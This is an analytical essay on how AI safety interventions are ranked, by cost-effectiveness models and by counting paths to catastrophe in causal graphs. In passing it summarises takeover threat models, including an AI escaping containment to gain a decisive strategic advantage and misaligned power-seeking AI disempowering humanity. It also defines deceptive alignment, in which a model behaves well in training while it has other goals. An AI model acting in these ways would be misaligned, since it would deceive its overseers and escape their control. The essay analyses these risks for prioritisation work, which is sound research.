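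The middle benchmark is technical AI safety research. It assumes that the AI safety community has 300 to 10,000 members, who have worked for three to seven years on average at a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 each per year, and that the community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. These assumptions give a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

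| Benchmark | Median cost per basis point | Mean cost per basis point | Mean basis points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund eagerly if cheaper | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | 0.288 |
| Technical safety research | $26.7 million | $93.8 billion | 0.136 |
| Reject if more expensive | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | 0.00066 |

The mean cost per basis point for technical research is 3,500 times the median, because the calculation includes some cases in which the research achieved almost nothing and each basis point was therefore extremely expensive. By mean cost, technical research is fourteen times worse than the level at which a funder should reject a project, but by the mean number of basis points per million dollars, it is about 200 times better than that level. The second measure is the right one for a funder with a fixed budget because it gives the expected impact of the money. Averaging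 cost per basis point sounds equally sensible but can reverse the ranking even when the inputs are the same.

The inputs for the middle benchmark are uncertain too. SoGive suspected that the community was smaller, and had reduced risk more, than assumed. The essay acknowledges that the community's total effect may have been negative, but it doesn't account for possible harms, such as drawing ambitious people's attention to how powerful AI could become.

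### Twelve hypothetical projects

A model can include the danger of doing harm explicitly. In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Laura Duffy modelled twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk from any source. None of them is a real project. Each scenario has four inputs: the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the reduction in risk if it is, and the size of the increase if the project backfires, as a fraction of that reduction. The expected reduction is then

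chance of any effect × (chance of good − chance of harm × relative size of harm) × reduction if good

Duffy counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and converted the result into years of healthy life. Half of the scenarios are enough to show the pattern.

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that the effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion, if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
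|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |

Scenarios 3 and 4 differ only in the probability that the project helps, given that it has any effect, and this difference doubles the expected reduction. Duffy considers scenarios 10, 11 and 12 implausible, so scenario 11 mainly shows what a spectacular result would require.

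Because the inputs are so rough, Duffy treats two options as competitive unless one is at least ten times as good as the other. This rule is sensible, and it leaves seven of the nine scenarios she considers possible (numbers 3 to 9) tied, since they all lie within a factor of 9.6 of one another.

When expected values are this close, attitudes to risk can decide the order. Scenario 7, a reliable project with a moderate effect, and scenario 9, a long shot with a large one, are almost level at 844 and 806 healthy years per $1,000. But scenario 9 has an 80% chance of doing nothing and a 9% chance of raising the risk of catastrophe, so a philanthropist who particularly dislikes wasting money or making things worse would rate it much lower. In both of Duffy's models of this attitude, even a low level of aversion makes scenario 9 worse than not spending the money. Donations for malaria nets, which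 buy only 19 healthy years per $1,000, then easily beat it.

Scenario 7 remains positive in one of these two models and turns negative in the other. The negative value is odd, because scenarios 4 and 10 are positive in that same model and differ from scenario 7 only in how much risk a successful project removes: one removes less and the other more. The negative value may be an accident of the simulation. Either way, a funder shouldn't drop a project because of one cell in a table like this.

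Risk aversion can make existential risk projects more or less attractive relative to other causes, depending on what the donor wants to avoid. They become more attractive to donors who want to avoid the worst outcomes, and less attractive to those who want to avoid wasting their own money.

Duffy lists several ways in which the scenarios favor existential risk work. For example, all twelve give the work a positive expected value, and a project that backfires always does less harm than a successful one does good. The model also does not include diminishing returns.

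### Research years and viewer-minutes

Modellers often rank real programmes by an intermediate result that is easier to estimate than a fall in risk. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) presents a model, built for the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that counts quality-adjusted research years. Each is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resistant to inputs designed to fool them).

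The model calculates a programme's benefit by multiplying the participants' working time by their chance of becoming researchers, their ability, the relevance of their topic, their productivity and their chance of staying in AI, then discounting by 20% for each year of delay. It sums this over their careers and subtracts what they would have done without the programme. In a simple example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and moves them from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness for careers of 58 years. Ignoring the discount and the other adjustments, the benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per $1 million.

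| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

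The order of the four student programmes is surprisingly stable. As the modellers added factors in stages, the stipends ranked first and the Atlas Fellowship last at every stage, even though the absolute figures rose and fell by factors of up to 70. Much of this stability again comes from adjustments that cancel out. Adjusting for productivity, people leaving the field and delay reduces the results for the stipends and the summer course by nearly the same factor, around 50, because both produce researchers at about the same time. The student group's result falls by a factor of only 20, since some of its members are already doing PhDs. The group would therefore rank first if research were extremely urgent, and joint last if research could wait.

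The comparison with paying researchers directly is much less firm. The scientist and the PhD student in the table work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. The cost-effectiveness model treats this topic as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It also gives both researchers ten times the average ability, while it rates most of the other students as about average. If the scientist had average ability, the estimate for funding them would drop from 170 to 17, moving this option from second place to fifth, behind the summer course. Views about which topics are relevant matter even more, and the modellers note that two plausible views could lead to final results a thousandfold apart. They describe most of their inputs as first-pass guesses. They could not discuss the Atlas Fellowship numbers with the organisers, who were too busy, so they leaned towards optimistic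 estimates to compensate.

A more basic limitation is that the model estimates how much research an intervention produces, but not how much that research reduces risk. In a review of 34 areas of AI safety for Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argues that research reduces risk only when governments put it to use, so he considers policy advocacy neglected. To estimate risk reduction, the formula would also have to include the chance that somebody acts on the research and the fraction of risk that this would remove. These factors cancel in a comparison of two student programmes whose graduates do similar work, but not in a comparison of a student programme with a lobbying campaign.

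The same problem affects a newer model, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, which ranks video channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen started with communications partly because its metrics are the easiest to get, and chose YouTube because its data were the most readily available. That is a reasonable place to start, but it means the interventions with published cost-effectiveness figures are those with countable outputs, which may not be the best ones.

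Some comparisons use an assumption about returns in place of most data about outputs. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026) assumes that AI aligned with human wishes has perhaps a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals. If returns are logarithmic, alignment-to-animals is more cost-effective as long as it gets less than 20% of the funding for alignment-in-general, other things being equal. Dickens thinks it gets much less. The order in this argument depends on the 20% guess, a count of current funding and the assumption about returns. The full model develops the argument by estimating what progress on each problem costs.

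### How often the favourite is really better

If a model puts one project's median cost-effectiveness at three times another's, the chance that the first is truly better depends on how uncertain the two estimates are. Modellers usually treat cost-effectiveness as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the true value could easily be a seventh of the median or seven times it, and the 95% range runs from a fiftieth of the median to fifty times it.

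That is about right for this field. The range given above for technical safety research, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, implies a log standard deviation of 2 if it is meant to cover 90% of the possibilities.

When two such estimates are independent, the difference between their natural logarithms has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, which is 0.39 standard deviations above zero, so a project whose estimate is three times as high as another's is truly better about 65% of the time. The probability rises to 79% with a tenfold gap, Duffy's limit for a tie, and reaches 95% with a gap of roughly a hundredfold.

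A funder who has to pick one project should still pick the first, since 65% is higher than 35%. But the funder shouldn't describe the second as a worse project, and should be willing to spend a little on finding out more before committing a large sum.

The order is firmer if the two estimates share some of their uncertainty. Suppose that three quarters of the variance in each comes from common factors, such as whether current research will apply to future models at all. These factors raise or lower the value of both projects together, so they don't affect which is better, and the probability that the first project is better rises to 78%. Rankings of similar programmes, like the four for students, are therefore more reliable than rankings that mix student stipends with treaties. Separate error ranges for each option don't show how much of the uncertainty is shared, so readers can't tell from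 them how firm the order is.

Uncertainty also inflates the estimate for whichever option ranks first. If someone estimates the value of ten equally good projects, with independent errors that have a log standard deviation of 2, the project with the largest overestimate will rank first, and its estimate will typically be about twenty times too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It doesn't require dishonesty or wishful thinking, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when each is right on average. The effect grows with the number of options and the size of the errors, so it is worst for long lists of speculative projects.

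The usual correction is to pull each estimate towards what was plausible before anyone built the model. If true cost-effectiveness varies between projects with a log standard deviation of p, and the estimate has an error with a log standard deviation of e, the estimate deserves a weight of

p² ÷ (p² + e²)

on the logarithmic scale. Let p be 1. A speculative project with an error of 2 has an estimate 100 times the typical project's. Its weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the corrected figure is 100^0.2, or 2.5 times the typical project's. A second project has an estimate only ten times the typical one, but solid evidence keeps the error down to 0.5. Its weight is 0.8 and its corrected figure is 6.3. The second project now comes first, although the raw estimates put it far behind.

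If all the estimates are equally uncertain and start from the same expectation, the correction shrinks the gaps between them but doesn't change their order. It changes the order only when some estimates rest on better evidence than others. In practice the quality of evidence nearly always differs, and the correction then tends to favour modest projects with known effects over ambitious, untried ones.

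The result depends heavily on p, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much projects really differ, so an advocate of ambitious projects could object that the correction builds in a prejudice. If p is 3 instead of 1, the speculative project's weight rises to 0.69 and its corrected figure to 24, against 9.4 for the other project, so the speculative project ranks first again. Someone who believes that a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest can therefore reasonably trust a very high estimate more than someone who doesn't. To apply the correction, people have to state what they believe about this, which the raw ranking leaves hidden.

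### A matrix of percentages without sources

The cost-effectiveness models discussed so far all have authors who explain where their guesses came from. A Longterm Wiki page, last updated in February 2026, matches more than 15 AI safety interventions to particular risks and gives effectiveness percentages, but its summary is labeled in the page's own data as the work of a language model. The summary compares three kinds of technical work: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model with bad intentions.

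| Approach | Effectiveness | Funding in dollars | Current share | Recommended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 10–20% | over $400 million | 40% | 25% |
| Interpretability | 40–50% | $52 million | 15% | 30% |
| AI control | 70–80% ("theoretical") | $10 million | none given | 20% |

The funding figures are inconsistent. If the $400 million that supposedly goes to RLHF is 40% of the total, the total is $1 billion, and interpretability's $52 million is about 5% of it, not 15%. If $52 million is 15%, the total is about $350 million, less than the figure for RLHF alone. Impatient_Longtermist puts all AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. Different definitions of safety funding could explain the gap, since companies also use RLHF to make their products more helpful, but the summary doesn't define the term.

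The effectiveness percentages are even harder to interpret. The one for RLHF refers to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it has other goals, but the summary names no risk for the other two. It also doesn't specify whether "40–50%" is a chance of success or a fraction of the risk removed, which are separate factors in the formula, and it cites no study or survey for any of the numbers. "Theoretical" effectiveness for AI control presumably means how well the method would work if everything went to plan, so it isn't directly comparable to a figure for RLHF as people actually use it.

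Even if every percentage were correct, the recommended shares wouldn't follow, because the percentages describe total impact and a funder deciding where to move money needs to know the marginal impact. Interpretability and control may still deserve more money, and plenty of researchers would say they do, but the matrix isn't independent evidence for that. The page's data fields for tractability, neglectedness and uncertainty are all empty.

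## How is a ranking made from the published literature?

To rank interventions by path count, the compiler collects papers on how AI could cause a catastrophe, breaks them into claims of the form "A leads to B", merges claims that mean the same thing, and links the resulting claims in a causal graph. The compiler then marks where each intervention would help, counts the paths to catastrophe that run through those points, and ranks the interventions by that count. Unlike a cost-effectiveness model, a path count doesn't require a guess about how much risk a project would remove, because it uses published arguments.

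Nobody seems to have published a ranking of interventions against AI catastrophe based on path counts alone. Researchers have drawn the graphs and attached interventions to them, but they generally have not counted the paths. The closest work is *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026), a proof of concept that ranks the events in one biorisk model by several measures of importance. The path counts below come from applying the procedure to diagrams whose makers did not count paths.

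### Which papers go in

A ranking made from published papers can include only the dangers those papers describe. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is a large systematic review of threat models, which are accounts of the causal steps by which AI could lead to existential catastrophe. The team searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, then asked researchers to send in work the search had missed, including blog posts and book chapters.

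A document qualifies if it develops a threat model or a scheme for classifying threat models. The team excludes documents that only cite someone else's threat model, which should prevent some repetition, and documents about mitigation that take the threat for granted. In May 2026 the team was still working through its list of candidates. It is asking which threat models exist and which categories writers use to sort them. Its stated aims don't include counting paths or ranking interventions.

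A review of dangers can reasonably leave out mitigation papers, but a ranking built from its corpus would have many paths to catastrophe and few interventions to place on them. A corpus of mitigation papers would supply many interventions but few paths, because many of these papers recommend a measure without specifying which risk it addresses.

Neither corpus includes ideas that experts never write down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on what AI safety experts believe, says that many of their ideas exist only in their heads and in conversation. It also found more opposition to the standard views than its author expected, so a graph built from papers may make the field look more united than it is.

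### From a sentence to an arrow

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, write: "If containment fails, then the ASI gains decisive strategic advantage." An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough for complete world domination. The words "if" and "then" mark a causal claim, so the extractor makes a node of each half and draws an arrow between them:

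containment fails → ASI gains decisive strategic advantage

In Barrett and Baum's model, a containment failure matters only if superintelligence is possible and somebody builds a "seed AI" that can improve itself repeatedly. Readers of the paper know these conditions from the context, but the arrow omits them, which makes containment failure look sufficient by itself.

Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so their claim that containment prevents such an advantage is true by definition. In a path count, the arrow drawn from this claim has the same weight as one based on an experiment.

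People can do this work by hand for a few papers, but they need software for hundreds. The best accuracy figures for such software come from the neighbouring field of AI security. *A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) describes a graph built from 780 papers on attacks against AI models and defences against them. The software could use only a fixed list of entities and relations, and had to support every claim with a verbatim quotation from the paper. It also kept contradictory claims separate, so if one paper found that a defence works and another found that an attack gets past it, the graph kept both findings.

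On a set of 600 claims that experts had checked, 92% of the claims the software extracted were correct. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of true claims it found, was 0.84. Together, these figures imply that it found about 77% of the true claims.

That is good for single claims, but the software captures a path only if it finds every arrow in it. If the errors are independent and each claim appears only once in the corpus, the chance of capturing a path is 60% for two arrows and 28% for five. About a third of the five-arrow paths in the finished graph would contain at least one false arrow. Extraction therefore favors short paths even before anything is counted. It also favors claims that many papers repeat, because the software has several chances to find them.

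Accuracy is probably lower for papers on catastrophe. Security papers mostly report experiments in fairly standard terms, whereas papers on superintelligence rely on hedged claims, hypothetical arguments and unstated premises. Language models can make mistakes even with lists of recommendations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reports that the models its team tried sometimes missed measures, combined several into one, or added ones that were not in the document, so the team had to check the whole database by hand. Those models were from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

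### When two claims mean the same

Writers often use different terms for the same event, and sometimes use one term for several events. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws flowcharts for six dangers, deliberately without numbers, and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two of them. Someone compiling a ranking has to decide whether these are one node or two, and whether either is the same as Barrett and Baum's "decisive strategic advantage". Chin counts loss of autonomy as a harm in itself, while Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of their model, that humanity's losing control of its destiny is not yet a catastrophe. Merging their nodes would therefore drop one of these positions from the ranking.

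Merging two similar nodes can change the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers describe four ways into one node and one way on to catastrophe, and three ways into a similar node and two ways on. There are 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10 paths through the nodes if they are kept separate, and 7 × 3 = 21 if they are merged. Now suppose that information security blocks three of the four ways into the first node, and audits block two of the three ways into the second. With separate nodes, audits rank higher because they block four paths and information security blocks three. Merging the nodes reverses the order, because information security then blocks nine paths and audits block six.

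Eleven of the 21 paths are new combinations that no paper describes, so they aren't really literature paths. Such combinations could still help find neglected dangers if an expert checks each one, since a real danger may run through two fields whose researchers never read each other's work. But this doesn't justify adding unchecked combinations to a score.

Merging too little also distorts the count, because the same path is then counted once for each wording. Marx has one language model propose mergers and a second check them, which should catch some blunders. But no software can settle how similar two events must be to count as one, because that depends on what the graph is for.

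### Five interventions on a fault tree

Barrett and Baum drew their model by hand as a fault tree, a diagram engineers have long used to analyse nuclear power plant safety. The catastrophe is at the top, and each layer below lists the events that could cause those above it. The layers are connected by AND gates, where all the events below must happen, and OR gates, where any one is enough.

In Barrett and Baum's model, a catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible, someone creates a self-improving seed AI, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals. Barrett and Baum took this structure from published work, relying heavily on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. Because the model covers only AI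 that improves itself, it excludes catastrophes caused by a terrorist using an ordinary chatbot.

They then added five interventions: review boards for risky research, encouraging safety research (for instance with more funding), enhancing human abilities so people can keep up with AI, confinement built into the AI, and enforcement, in which some AI systems stop others from gaining the advantage. By their description, the full tree has 50 bottom nodes, each with a single route to the top. The table shows how many routes each intervention acts on, first in the original model and then in a version with less detail about how safety efforts fail.

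| Intervention | Paths in the full model | Paths in the simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging safety research | 30 | 3 |
| Review boards | 10 | 10 |
| Enhancing human abilities | 3 | 3 |
| Confinement | 1 | 1 |
| Enforcement by other AI systems | 1 | 1 |

Safety research ranks first in the full model because Barrett and Baum divide its failures so finely. They consider three kinds of attempt to make an AI's goals safe: mathematical proof, training the AI as it grows, and anything else. Each can fail in five ways, either before or during the AI's rapid self-improvement, which gives 30 paths (3 × 5 × 2). If they had not divided the three kinds of attempt any further, review boards would rank first. Fourteen of the 30 paths pass through a catch-all node such as "other failure", which stands for possibilities that Barrett and Baum had not found in the literature.

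Barrett and Baum never meant their model to be used for counting, so none of this is a criticism of it. They describe the links as illustrative, and drew a separate arrow to each bottom node because an intervention may work better at one than at another. Review boards, for example, may have more influence over a large project to build a brain-like AI than over an AI that emerges from existing networks. A ranking most needs the sizes of these influences, which Barrett and Baum left for later work. Each event in the model is either true or false, with no probability attached.

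In two places they were unsure which gate to draw, so they wrote "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, safety fails only when all four measures fail. If the AI needs all four, safety fails when any one of them does. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is about 6% in the first case and 94% in the second, but both cases have four paths.

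An intervention can also raise the risk. Barrett and Baum warn, for example, that enhanced humans might build unsafe AI. If the compiler doesn't record whether each link raises or lowers the risk, harmful links add to an intervention's score just as helpful ones do.

### How long a path may be, and what to do with loops

Convergence Analysis, a research group, published simpler causal diagrams that cover existential risks in general, with bioengineering as the main example. The basic version has a single path of five arrows, which runs from the development of hazardous information through its spread and use to a harmful event, the collapse of civilisation and finally an existential catastrophe.

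The group then added three arrows as shortcuts. The developers may use the information themselves without spreading it, an accident during research may cause the harm directly, and the harmful event may lead to existential catastrophe without a collapse in between. These shortcuts raise the number of paths from one to six.

| Type of intervention | All six paths | Paths of at most three arrows |
|---|---|---|
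| Controlling what hazardous information people develop and spread | 6 | 3 |
| Limiting the damage once harm has begun | 6 | 3 |
| Preventing people from using the information | 4 | 1 |
| Helping civilisation recover from a collapse | 3 | 1 |
| Preventing research accidents | 2 | 2 |

Preventing research accidents ranks last when all six paths are included, but third when paths are limited to three arrows, even though the evidence about accidents is the same.

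Compilers of large graphs will want to limit path length, because the number of paths grows very fast. A graph with ten stages and three alternative events at each has only 30 events, but it has 59,049 paths if every event can lead to every event in the next stage. Long chains are also often less plausible, since every step has to happen. But a path's length depends partly on how much detail the writer gives. If a more detailed paper splits one step into four, its path can exceed the limit even when a vaguer paper with the same argument stays under it.

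Counting paths also requires a rule for loops. Competition between AI developers may lead them to cut corners, cutting corners speeds up their progress, and faster progress makes the competition fiercer. A path could go round this loop any number of times, so the count would be infinite. The usual remedy is to count only paths that never visit the same node twice, but this leaves the loop's effect out of the count. For example, Convergence Analysis notes that surviving a catastrophe could make people more cautious about later research. Adding an arrow from the harmful event back to research would leave the count at six, as if the caution made no difference.

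The group says it did not design the diagrams to capture feedback loops or to quantify risk or cost-effectiveness. It suggests that anyone who wants numbers break the relevant steps down further, add estimates and calculate the result. That would turn the diagram into a cost-effectiveness model.

### Language models that draw the graph

Barrett and Baum's approach takes a lot of expert time, and a later project to map arguments about AI risk, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), was also done by hand. Meyer's 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses language models to do this work. Its program, AMTAIR, produces a Bayesian network, a causal graph with probabilities attached. Each node has a probability for every combination of its direct causes, so a node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities.

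The program works in two stages. A language model first reads a text and lists each effect with its causes indented beneath it. The program turns this outline into questions, such as how likely developers are to deploy a dangerous system if they have strong incentives and the system deceives them. The language model then answers from the text where possible and otherwise fills in plausible values. Causal loops are not allowed, so the model has to break any that an argument contains.

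Meyer's main demonstration uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. AMTAIR turned the argument into a graph with 23 nodes and 29 arrows. For a second paper, on how near-term AI could add to existential risk, two people also made graphs by hand, which took them four to six hours each. AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The two people agreed almost perfectly on the main causes and how they were connected, but the probabilities they assigned differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

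This is probably the best argument for path counts. If careful readers of the same paper agree on what leads to what but not on how likely it is, a method that uses only the structure should be more reliable. But the evidence comes from only two readers and one paper. The readers also struggled to decide whether several passages about social media recommendations described one causal relationship or several, and Meyer notes that experts may differ over whether to include a minor influence. Such details hardly affect the overall causal account, but they can multiply the number of paths, as the three shortcuts did in Convergence Analysis's diagram.

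The thesis gives no accuracy score for the program, and Meyer describes its validation as preliminary. At least one set of published numbers is inconsistent. In an excerpt from the Carlsmith graph, humanity has a 20.8% chance of being disempowered, disempowerment leads to existential catastrophe 95% of the time, and there is no other route to catastrophe. That implies a 19.8% chance of catastrophe, but the excerpt gives 5%. This inconsistency would not affect a path count, but it could make an estimate of expected impact four times too high or too low.

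Meyer also works through one policy, mandatory safety certification before deployment. Meyer assumes that certification lowers the chance that developers deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of existential catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. Almost all of this drop comes from the assumption, because if catastrophe requires deployment, making deployment about four fifths less likely reduces the risk by about as much. Comparing several policies this way would produce a ranking, but someone would first have to guess how well each policy works, which a path count was supposed to make unnecessary.

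### Counting mentions instead of paths

A much simpler method counts how often documents mention each type of intervention, without using the graph. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a Californian bill. They sorted all but 16 of the measures into 23 categories. The table shows how the five most frequent categories and two others rank by number of measures and by number of documents.

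| Category | Measures | Place | Documents | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Risk management | 125 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Data governance | 57 | 3 | 7 | joint 12 |
| Monitoring after deployment | 50 | 4 | 9 | joint 8 |
| Risk disclosure | 44 | 5 | 11 | joint 3 |
| Security of models and infrastructure | 32 | 9 | 11 | joint 3 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 21 | 5 | joint 19 |

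The number of measures depends heavily on how long the documents are. The generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203 measures, and a British government paper supplied 170. Together they account for 45% of the database. The Californian bill supplied ten. Counting each document once per category removes this effect, and data governance then falls from third place to joint twelfth.

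Two of the 13 documents, by Schuett and colleagues and by Uuk and colleagues, are expert surveys, so a measure can enter the database because survey organisers put it on their questionnaire. If this count and those surveys favour the same measures, they agree partly because the count draws on the surveys.

A ranking depends as much on how its categories are drawn as on which documents are included. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is considering whether to divide its testing and auditing category, for instance by whether insiders or outsiders do the testing. If the category were split evenly, risk management would rank first. Risk management is also broad, and includes both assessments of an AI laboratory's safety framework and the checks a company makes before buying an AI product.

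*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticizes MIT's categories for relying solely on published literature, and adds measures that people used in real AI incidents. This helps only with ordinary harms, which have a record of what people tried.

Saeri and colleagues did not set out to produce a ranking, and they warn that how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance. Their documents cover every kind of AI risk and mostly address the companies that build or deploy the systems, so bans and treaties rarely appear. The MIT AI Risk Initiative especially notes how rarely the documents mention model alignment, which it considers fundamental to preventing catastrophe. Alignment has nine measures and ranks two places below the management of AI's environmental impact, which has eleven.

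## Does appearing on more published paths to catastrophe mean preventing more of it?

A path count puts interventions in the right order if four conditions hold. Every path is equally likely. The paths don't overlap, so at most one of them can lead to catastrophe. Every intervention removes the same share of the risk on each path where it appears, and all the interventions cost the same. The expected impact of an intervention is then

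number of paths × probability of each path × share of that probability removed

and interventions differ only in the first factor.

Counting paths requires no probability estimates, but ranking interventions by that count amounts to assuming that all the probabilities, effects and costs are equal. Even rough estimates would often be better than that assumption.

### Twelve paths to an unlikely scenario

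Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in three scenarios, at most one of which can happen, with invented probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%. Three interventions each work against one of these scenarios.

| Intervention | Paths | Probability of its scenario | Cut in that probability | Cost | Percentage points removed | Points removed per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1% | 20% | $10 million | 0.2 | 0.2 |
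| B | 2 | 6% | 20% | $40 million | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 5 | 3% | 10% | $5 million | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The interventions rank A, C, B by path count; B, C, A by total reduction in risk; and C, B, A by reduction in risk per dollar.

A comes last on both measures of impact mainly because its scenario is unlikely. If the 19 paths in the table are the only ones, treating them as equally likely gives A's scenario 6.3 of the 10 percentage points of total risk, when its true share is 1. Even if A eliminated its scenario, it would remove less risk than B does by cutting a likelier scenario by a fifth. The 12 paths may be 12 real ways for things to go wrong, but the scenario's 1% probability already includes all of them. There may also be 12 because one writer described the scenario in great detail, or because many papers repeated one argument.

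The compiler needs at least rough probabilities, because giving each scenario the same weight, however many paths lead to it, still produces the wrong ranking. With 3.33% for each scenario, A and C would tie for first place per dollar, at 0.67 points per $10 million.

A path also doesn't show how well an intervention works. An arrow from audits to deception, for instance, shows that audits help, but not whether they remove 1% of the risk or half of it. Paths also leave out cost. B removes four times as much risk as C but costs eight times as much, so C is the better use of a small budget. If B cost less than $20 million, it would come first on both measures.

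Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), measures how far two rankings agree. It compares the order of every possible pair of options:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A, B and C make three pairs. The path count and the total reduction put all three pairs in opposite orders, so τ is (0 − 3) ÷ 3, or −1. The path count and the reduction per dollar both put C above B but put the two pairs that include A in opposite orders, so τ is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −1/3.

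In this example, a funder would do better to choose at random than to follow the count. But it is easy to invent numbers that make a method look bad, and even two unrelated rankings of three options are exact opposites one time in six. The example shows that a count can reverse the correct order, but not how often this happens.

A fairer test would assume that the count is partly right. Suppose the reduction per dollar is proportional to the number of paths, multiplied by other factors unrelated to it, and that all of these are lognormal. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1 for the count and 2 for the other factors combined, the latter being the figure used earlier for cost-effectiveness estimates. The correlation between the logarithms of the count and the reduction per dollar is then 1 ÷ √(1² + 2²), or 0.45, which gives a τ of about 0.30. The count would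 put 65% of pairs of interventions in the right order, against 50% for a coin toss. Assuming proportionality is generous to the count, since splitting a path into several raises the count without adding any risk.

### When blocking one cause is enough

Paths in a causal graph nearly always overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines several routes to extinction and other permanent losses, and treats them as neither mutually exclusive nor independent. For example, human misuse may involve autonomous AI systems, and a careless organisation may give dangerous users more access.

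Adding up the probabilities of overlapping paths overstates the risk. In another invented case, a catastrophe can start only if a particular event happens, and that event has a probability of 10%. Ten routes then lead from the event to catastrophe, each with an independent 50% chance of being open. Each full path has a probability of 5%, so the ten probabilities add up to 50%. The true risk is just under 10%, because all ten paths depend on the first event.

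An intervention that blocks five of the ten routes lowers the risk only from 9.99% to 9.69%, a relative reduction of 3%, because at least one of the other five routes will almost certainly be open. If nine routes are already blocked, blocking the tenth removes the remaining five percentage points of risk. The value of blocking a route therefore depends heavily on how many others are still open, which a path count doesn't measure.

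The opposite happens when a catastrophe requires several conditions to all hold, because blocking any one of them prevents it. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter on the thinking behind AMTAIR, Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six premises, including that AI systems have incentives to seek power and that they are misaligned despite safety efforts. If the premises form a single chain, halving the probability of any one of them halves the risk, other things being equal. An intervention that did this would still have a path count of only 1.

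The essay *Every point of intervention* is about how to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from killing everyone, which it describes as the expected outcome by default. It argues that when a disaster has many necessary conditions, people should work on all of them. In its example, five events, each with a probability of 90%, must all occur for a disaster to follow. If they are independent, the probability of disaster is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Lowering one event's probability to 80% reduces this to 52%, and lowering all five to 80% reduces it to 33%.

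On this arithmetic alone, though, concentrating on one event works slightly better. Cutting a single event's probability by 50 percentage points, from 90% to 40%, reduces the risk of disaster to 26%, which is lower than the risk after cutting 10 points from each of the five. The case for spreading effort depends on the essay's further assumption that each event has several alternative causes, some much easier to prevent than others. For instance, several funders might support the same research group, and only some of them may be open to persuasion. The first few points off each event's probability are then easier to achieve than the rest.

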